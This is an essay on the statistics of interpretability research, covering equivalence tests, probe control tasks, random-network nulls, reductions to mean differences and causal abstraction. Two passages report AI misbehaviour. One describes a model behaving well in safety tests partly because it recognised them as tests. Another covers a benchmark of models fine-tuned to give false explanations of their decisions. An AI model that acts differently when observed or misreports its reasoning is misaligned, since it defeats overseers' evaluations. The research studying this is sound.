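A significance test that finds no difference between two methods does not show that they perform equally well, though many claims of equal performance rest on such a test. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a non-significant result can mean that the difference is tiny, or that the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect a large one.

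In an equivalence test, the researcher assumes that two methods differ unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first chooses a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tests two hypotheses, that the true difference is at least m and that it is at most −m. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the methods are equivalent within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and m. Drug regulators use the same rule for generic drugs, with limits of 0.80 and 1.25 on the ratio of the generic's measured value to the original's.

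The table shows four invented results for a gap in AUROC, with a margin of 0.01.

| Measured gap | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | −0.012 to 0.020 | No | Not established |
| 0.004 | −0.001 to 0.009 | No | Yes |
| 0.006 | 0.003 to 0.009 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.022 to 0.038 | Yes | No |

The first two rows have the same gap and the same significance test result, but only the second is evidence of equivalence. In the third row, the difference is real but too small to matter.

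*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a widely used introduction, recommends fixing the margin in advance. The choice of margin changed the result in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compared ten pairs of designs for language models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing the data could have reported either result.

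*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) computes the smallest margin at which each of its results would pass an equivalence test. Because these margins come from the data, the paper uses them only to bound how large an effect could be, not to claim equivalence.

An equivalence test can be very likely to fail if there are too few training runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) revisits a comparison of two training methods whose AUROCs differed by less than 0.006. With two runs per method and a margin of 0.01, the equivalence test failed, and simulations showed that it had only about a 3% chance of passing. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance of passing would require 12 runs each.

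A larger test set can't replace those runs. If σ² is the variance between runs and v is the variance from the choice of test examples, the average of n runs, each tested on its own sample, has a variance of

(σ² + v)/n

Adding test examples reduces v but doesn't change σ². Computing the mean difference involves no randomness, so its σ² is zero for a fixed set of training examples. A researcher comparing it with a sparse autoencoder or CCS therefore needs to repeat runs only for the more elaborate method (inferred), but should try both methods on several samples of training data.

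Passing an equivalence test on AUROC shows only that two methods perform about equally well, as the mean difference and AurA do. A researcher who wants to replace one method with another for steering or erasure needs a separate equivalence margin for that use.

### A worked example: Geometric Evolution Maps

Henry's method, Geometric Evolution Maps, records how a concept's direction changes from layer to layer. The study covered 17 concepts, such as negation, sarcasm and urgency, in models with up to 14 billion parameters. At each layer, the direction is the difference between the means of the concept's two classes, scaled to length 1. The method divides the layers into zones, each around a peak in how well the two classes separate, and takes the direction at the end of a zone. The handoff layer is the next layer, or the model's last layer if the zone ends there.

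Writing out the method shows that the direction is a mean difference by definition, so only the choice of layer is new. That choice could matter, because directions changed a lot within a zone. The average cosine between the directions at a zone's first and last layers was 0.285.

To test the choice of layers, Henry projected the direction out at the handoff layers and measured how much separation remained at the model's final layer. For comparison, he did the same at the peak of each zone. Projecting the direction out at the handoff layers removed more separation in 341 of 493 model-concept pairs (69.2%).

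But the handoff layer is never earlier than the peak, and a later edit leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. The simpler method to test against is therefore editing any other layer at a similar depth. When each handoff layer was compared with one such layer, the handoff layer did better in only 263 of 493 cases (53.3%). This doesn't overturn the first result, because the comparisons are different, but it suggests that the original advantage came mostly from depth.

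An earlier version of the depth control compared edits at an average of 2.57 handoff layers with an edit at a single control layer, which was also much earlier in the network on average. The handoff layers won 94.5% of the time, which seemed to support the method strongly. Matching the number and depth of the edits removed nearly all of the advantage, and Henry withdrew the claim.

The 53.3% result doesn't prove that the layers are equivalent, since it comes from a non-significant test (p = 0.456) with no equivalence margin. Results also varied widely between models, with the handoff layers winning for all 17 concepts in three models and for at most one concept in four others. Henry considers the measurements from those four unreliable for separate reasons, and without them the rate is 61.2%. In most cases, at least one control layer also came from inside a zone, because no later layer was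 available. The data therefore don't establish an advantage for the handoff layer or rule out a modest one.

### The mean difference against its rivals

Henry also compared the mean difference with the first uncentred principal component of the pair differences, across 102 combinations of six models and 17 concepts. He registered in advance that he would count the two as equivalent if the average gap in AUROC was below 0.01 and its 95% confidence interval stayed within ±0.02.

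The mean difference was better by 0.0071 at the handoff layer, with an interval from 0.0033 to 0.0111, and by 0.0045 at the peak. Both results met the rule and were also statistically significant, like the result in the third row of the table of invented results. The handoff result would have narrowly failed if the margin had been 0.01 instead of 0.02.

By the algebra in an earlier section, the uncentred component approaches δ when the class separation is large compared with the variation between pairs. Henry's results follow this pattern across the 204 combinations of cell and layer:

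| Cosine between the two directions | Combinations | Average advantage of the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.99 | 111 | 0.003 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 67 | 0.025 |
| Below 0.90 | 26 | 0.139 |

However, these figures don't fit the headline result. Their average, weighted by the number of combinations, is about 0.028, nearly five times the average of the two headline gaps and too large to meet the rule. The two sets of numbers can't both be plain averages over the same comparisons. The breakdown still supports the algebra, but it weakens the claim of overall equivalence.

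Across the same 102 cells, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.965 for the mean difference. In the 54 cells where the mean difference already scored at least 0.99, logistic regression added only 0.002, but it couldn't have added more than 0.01. In the 22 cells where the mean difference scored below 0.95, logistic regression added 0.119.

Many of the hard cells involved threat severity, causation and authorisation. Logistic regression did at least as well on these concepts as on the others, so the activations contained the information in linear form but the mean difference did not capture it. Both methods did worse than usual on deception, possibly because the labels were poor. A researcher who tested only easy concepts would have concluded that the probe reduces to a mean difference.

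### Control tasks for probes

The tests so far compare two methods on the same network. A researcher can also keep the method and change the data or the network so that the claimed finding can't be present. If the method still reports it, the original score needs a simpler explanation.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes an early test of this kind, for probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. A flexible probe might memorise which words are nouns, so Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict that label instead. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

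Popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective. The control also changed the comparison between layers, because probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second but much less selective.

Later papers questioned the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control task, so the best control probe only memorises each word's label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. By that measure it was the least selective probe, but a comparison with random models suggested the opposite. The likely problem is that activations also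 help with the control task, because they identify the word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the activations, instead of by accuracy. A probe that memorises many arbitrary labels therefore gets a worse score.

Researchers still use control tasks, now often designed around a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into a run without that reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could succeed just by recognising position. The control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, so that only position could still predict them. All 50 probes beat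 their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so position alone can't explain their success.

### The dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

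"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" reproduces this with BERT, a language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The experiment ran 300 film reviews through the random network and correlated each principal component at each layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were statistically significant before correcting for the number of tests, though they probably wouldn't be afterward. But a probe on the same activations also did better than guessing, and that result is harder to dismiss.

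The proposed remedy is to run the full analysis on many random networks as well as the trained one. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a test this small can reach the usual 5% threshold. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of random networks, B. The heatmap randomisation tests use the same idea but don't compute a formal p-value.

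The paper applied this test to three probing results, each with 100 random networks:

| Task and model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer is clearly better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Locations of places, Pythia-160M | Even the input embeddings are far better | The final layers are significantly better |

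The sentiment result shows that above-chance accuracy is weak evidence of learning. A random network still preserves much of the information about which words are in a review, so the probe may have been doing something close to counting positive and negative words. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since a non-significant difference, which this again was, doesn't rule that out, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

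The other two tests left part of the original finding intact. For locations, the random versions kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers did somewhat better. Most of the apparent map of the world was therefore already in the place-name embeddings, but the trained layers added to it.

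The right null model depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered at all, while randomising all but the embeddings tests whether the later layers added anything. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random, which takes very little compute but is useful only for claims that depend on particular axes, such as a claim that a single neuron represents a concept. A mean difference rotates along with the data and gives every example exactly the same score as before, and so does a ridge probe. Rotation would therefore give a p-value of 1 for either method, however much the network had learned.

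## What does a reduction say about claims to have understood a mechanism?

A reduction mainly weakens claims that a method has revealed how a network works, or that the method finds more than a simpler one would. An exact reduction weakens these claims more than a tie on a benchmark does. A reduction rarely undermines the claim that the network represents or uses some information.

### Four claims

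Suppose a researcher has a theory of how a chat model tracks the user's mood, and uses the theory to derive a method for computing an anger vector. The vector detects angry messages accurately, and adding it to the activations makes the model apologise more. Someone then shows that the vector is exactly δ, the mean difference between activations on angry and calm messages.

Both results still hold, because δ detects anger equally well and has the same effect on the model. But they no longer support the theory, because anyone could have computed this vector without the theory, and the vector could look the same whether the model tracks mood through a conversation or just reacts to swear words. The theory may still be true, but it needs other evidence, such as a correct prediction about how the activations change when the user calms down.

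| Claim | Evidence it needs | Effect of an exact reduction to δ | Effect of a tie with δ on a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Detection that beats a null model | None | None |
| The model uses it | An edit that changes behaviour | None | None |
| The method shows how the model computes it | Intermediate steps that correctly predict the effects of edits | The method's output no longer supports it | The benchmark score no longer supports it |
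| The method beats simpler ones | A fair comparison | Refutes it for δ | Refutes it for that task only |

A reduction can even strengthen the first claim. If a plain average detects a concept in new examples, nobody can object that a complicated decoder computed the answer itself. The last column applies to SHIFT, which tied with deleting gendered words. That tie is little evidence of how SHIFT would do on harder tasks.

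### Why a correct result may not support the claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

1. *Estimation error:* the result depends on the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or it comes from many tests without a correction.
2. *Misspecification:* even the best explanation of the allowed type fits badly, as when a single direction has to represent seven days of the week.
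3. *Non-identifiability:* several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
4. *Mismatch:* the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about, as when a researcher decodes a concept with a probe and concludes that the network computes it.

Reductions are most useful for finding the fourth problem, a mismatch between what was measured and what is claimed. An elaborate method can obscure what the researcher has measured. Once the algebra shows that the method computes a difference between two averages, readers can much more easily judge whether such a difference could support the claim. Tests on random networks also catch many of these mismatches.

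Non-identifiability is harder to fix. Suppose two entries of an activation are always equal, but the next layer uses only the first. Probes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) then make identical predictions. The paper's main remedy for such ambiguity is to restrict the allowed explanations, for example by preferring simple ones. Here, a penalty on the squared weights would select (½, ½), which is a unique answer but wrongly suggests that the model uses both entries. Changing only the second entry would show that the model doesn't use it.

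The results of edits can also be ambiguous, because a network can contain several pathways that are each enough to produce a behaviour. The remedy is to test more kinds of edit. Testing fewer can't help, because any explanation that correctly predicted the results of all the original edits will still fit, and wrong explanations that failed only on the dropped edits will now fit too.

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, show that a unique answer isn't necessarily useful. They treated a transformer's layers as steps in time and fitted a matrix that predicts features of one layer's activations from those of the layer before. Under their assumptions, the estimated eigenvalues converge to a single correct set as the amount of data grows. But the corresponding directions predicted the effects of ablations (removing parts of an activation) on a language task better than random directions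 did and worse than ordinary principal components did.

### Patterns that come from the arithmetic

Some patterns look too regular to be accidental but would appear in almost any data. For example, when researchers record all of a neural network's weights after each training step, apply PCA and plot the first few components, the path is often smooth and most of the variance is in the first two components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a random walk has the same properties, so these properties alone don't show that training follows a simple route.

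Independent random steps are almost orthogonal if the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. With steps of length 1, the squared distance between the positions at times s and t is therefore close to |s − t|. A PCA plot depends only on the distances between points, apart from reflections, so all such walks give nearly the same plot. In a walk of n steps, the position along component k at time t is proportional to

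(1/k) cos(πkt/n)

and the component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. This is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, a plot of the first two components is always a parabola.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein examined the training paths of two image classifiers, a linear model and a ResNet-50. The distribution of variance across principal components resembled that of a random walk with a steady drift. A smooth curve with most of its variance in two components is therefore not evidence that training took a simple route. The resemblance doesn't show that training is random, though, since the drift may be what improves the network.

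A second example is about how language models organise concepts. A model has an unembedding vector for every token, and it scores next tokens by comparing these vectors with its final activation. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the linear representation hypothesis to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". They whitened the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B and computed a vector for each concept. The "animal" vector was orthogonal to the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors, as their theory predicted for a category and its subcategory. Related categories also formed the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle.

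In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on concepts that should not fit this pattern. They made up five nonsense categories, each containing about 100 unrelated things, and these had the same geometry. The animal categories also had it when the unembedding vectors were random. The vectors for joy and sadness were orthogonal too, although one would expect vectors for opposite emotions to point in roughly opposite directions.

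A small calculation shows why the nonsense categories fit. If a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening makes the token vectors equally long and orthogonal, apart from a small effect of centring. Put any three tokens a, b and c in a made-up category, and let its vector be their average, u = (a + b + c)/3. If the token vectors have length 1, then

uᵀa = 1/3 and uᵀu = 3/9 = 1/3, so uᵀ(a − u) = 0

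The category vector is therefore orthogonal to the difference between a member and the category, whatever the tokens mean. (Golechha and colleagues use sums in their own example, for which this particular relation fails, but averages repair it.)

Real vocabularies are larger than the number of dimensions, so the relation is only approximate. With Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, random vectors typically have cosines of about 0.02. The simplices are also unsurprising, because a few points in so many dimensions almost never lie inside the shape formed by the others. Both patterns are present in Gemma's whitened vectors, but they would be there without any training, so they can't show that training arranged concepts in a hierarchy.

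### What a reduction is worth

The harshest criticism of a method that reduces to a simple statistic, that its machinery adds nothing to the statistic, is fair when the reduction is exact and researchers presented the machinery as the reason to believe the result. It is less fair for conditional reductions such as the one from optimal transport, where the theory also predicts when δ should fail.

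On a more positive view, the success of a simple statistic is itself a fact about the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, for example, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 language models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

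They then translated these averages into related words and used the averages to steer the model. An AI agent that saw the results and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. The best agent that didn't see the results identified it in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the average worked so well because the models had overfitted. All the training texts shared a topic, so a model could lower its loss by always representing that topic. They tested this in three models by replacing the part of the fine-tuned activation along the average difference with the original model's value. The models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the effect, and ordinary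 chat training left little or no trace.

The simple statistic therefore revealed something about how these models were trained, and also a weakness in using them to test interpretability methods. A method that succeeds on them may be detecting an artefact of narrow training.

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn warn against trusting metrics too much in a young field, although they don't object to quantitative research where it fits. They argue that interpretability is still working out which hypotheses to consider, and that a single number discards most of the information that could suggest new ones. In their own dictionary learning work, one technique looked promising based on summary statistics until they inspected the features. They also see a risk that researchers will carefully measure a quantity without knowing whether it tracks the property they care about.

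Their alternative is the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or an artefact of measurement. One of their examples is the cells Robert Hooke saw under a microscope. They exclude some heatmaps because the visible structure may come from the input image.

This exclusion is essential, but it's hard to apply by eye. The parabola from a random walk and the simplices formed by nonsense categories look nothing like noise. In both cases, researchers discovered the artefact only by deriving the pattern or reproducing it with random data. So a researcher who relies on a striking pattern still needs a null model, even when there is no benchmark.

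Christopher Potts, who co-created *AxBench*, sympathises with the case for free exploration but thinks it can make it harder for new ideas to get noticed. He argues that without benchmarks, a field follows fashion and well-known groups get attention whatever they do. With benchmarks, people will at least consider an unfamiliar idea if it scores well. He accepts that benchmarks can also encourage people to keep refining old ideas, but notes that his group built *AxBench* in a few months on a small budget, so a large company could easily keep making new ones.

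These positions conflict less if they apply to different stages of research. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" exempts exploratory work from its framework because such work produces hypotheses rather than testing them. But the exemption can't cover a paper that then claims its method reveals a mechanism or beats simpler methods.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks and moved towards judging methods by their usefulness. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately and sparsely they rebuilt activations. It learned little from those scores, and more from testing the prediction that probes on sparse features would generalise better to new kinds of data, which was mostly false.

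The team now recommends choosing a task on which success would be real evidence of progress, and trying the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used this case to argue for simple steering, which had worked better than more complex methods.

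On this view a reduction is good news because it gives the same result with less effort. One critic replied in the comments that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be useful for. Another commenter answered that most progress comes from smaller, practical steps.

A useful vector still needs controls. If an edit raises the rate of bad behaviour, it may have exposed a hidden tendency or just disrupted the model, and comparing the edit with random vectors of the same length helps to tell which. A useful vector supports only the first two claims in the table, and predicting how a model will behave in a very different situation may still require the third.

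### Do causal methods escape?

Probes show only that information is present, so many researchers prefer methods that edit activations. One popular approach, causal abstraction, tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. It works as follows:

1. Propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable. For the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the variable could be whether the giver is the first or second person named.
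2. Learn an invertible map from the activation to a new set of coordinates, and assign some of them to the variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, copy those coordinates from the second input to the first, and convert the result back into an activation.
4. Check whether the network's answer matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. The usual map is a rotation, so the edit is linear. If it copies only the coordinate along one unit vector v, the new activation is

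h + vᵀ(h′ − h)v

where h′ is the activation for the second input. Averaged over examples h without a concept and h′ with it, the change is (vᵀδ)v. This equals δ when v points along δ, so even this method can amount, on average, to adding the mean difference. In practice, training chooses v, and it may choose a different direction.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The most important are that every input produces a different activation at each layer, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that produces it. The map can then in effect identify both inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer, so the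 computation that the researcher attributes to the network happens in the map.

Their experiments show that training can find such maps, even for networks that can't do the task. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the sentence task. With a flexible map, randomly initialised models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the match was almost perfect throughout training. With a linear map, accuracy followed the model's own performance more closely but was sometimes higher, so the linear map may also have learned part of the task.

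A result from Sutter and colleagues limits this criticism, because their flexible map failed when they used different names for training and testing. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose a map that has only fitted its training examples. But the maps in their main experiments worked on unseen examples, so an ordinary test set isn't enough.

They see no principled way to decide how complex the map may be. Restricting it to linear maps is reasonable if the network represents the variable linearly, but a researcher then has to assume this rather than discover it. The difficulty of limiting complexity is also a reason to use simple edits. A fixed vector such as δ is the same for every input, so it can't compute a separate answer for each one. If adding it has the predicted effect, the network must have done any computation that depends on the input.

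### What internal access adds to questioning the model

Even a method that reveals something real may be unnecessary if asking the model reveals the same thing. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-2B. Each copy made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the copies learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

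A language model tried to infer a copy's rule from ten of the copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool as well. A second language model then used the inferred rule to predict 90 more decisions. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±2 points.

| Information besides ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
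|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP, another gradient-based method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens (early guesses at the next token) | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but the predictor considers only decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

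When the copies explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. Otherwise, the two gradient-based methods did best among the tools, and the other three gave no reliable improvement. RelP's advantage was larger with fewer decisions to learn from. With three instead of ten, it added about 10 points for copies with no explanation or a false one.

The last row shows the result for a program that had no access to the model's internals but knew that the rules were decision trees. It found trees consistent with the ten decisions and combined their votes. For copies with false explanations, it scored only 0.2 points below RelP. An auditor wouldn't normally know the form of the rule, so this isn't a fair comparison in practice, but it shows that a good assumption can help about as much as access to the internals.

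RelP had a clearer advantage at identifying which facts the rule used. Without explanations, it raised the F1 score from 62% to 78%, compared with 68% for the decision-tree program.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools failed. For each tool, they measured how much of the variation in its scores was explained by which fact was being scored, and how much more was explained by whether the rule used that fact. Whether the rule used the fact explained a further 56% of the variation for RelP and 19% for the gradient, but only 2% for the logit lens, where the fact's identity explained 47%. The logit lens mostly detected that a fact was present in the prompt, which is the first claim in the table of claims, but the auditor needed the second.

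These results come from a small model and short, artificial rules. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in such a favourable setting are unlikely to succeed in real audits. That is plausible, but the setting may be less favourable to sparse autoencoders than it seems. The test used existing autoencoders for Gemma, and fine-tuning could have stored the new rule in directions that their dictionaries don't contain.
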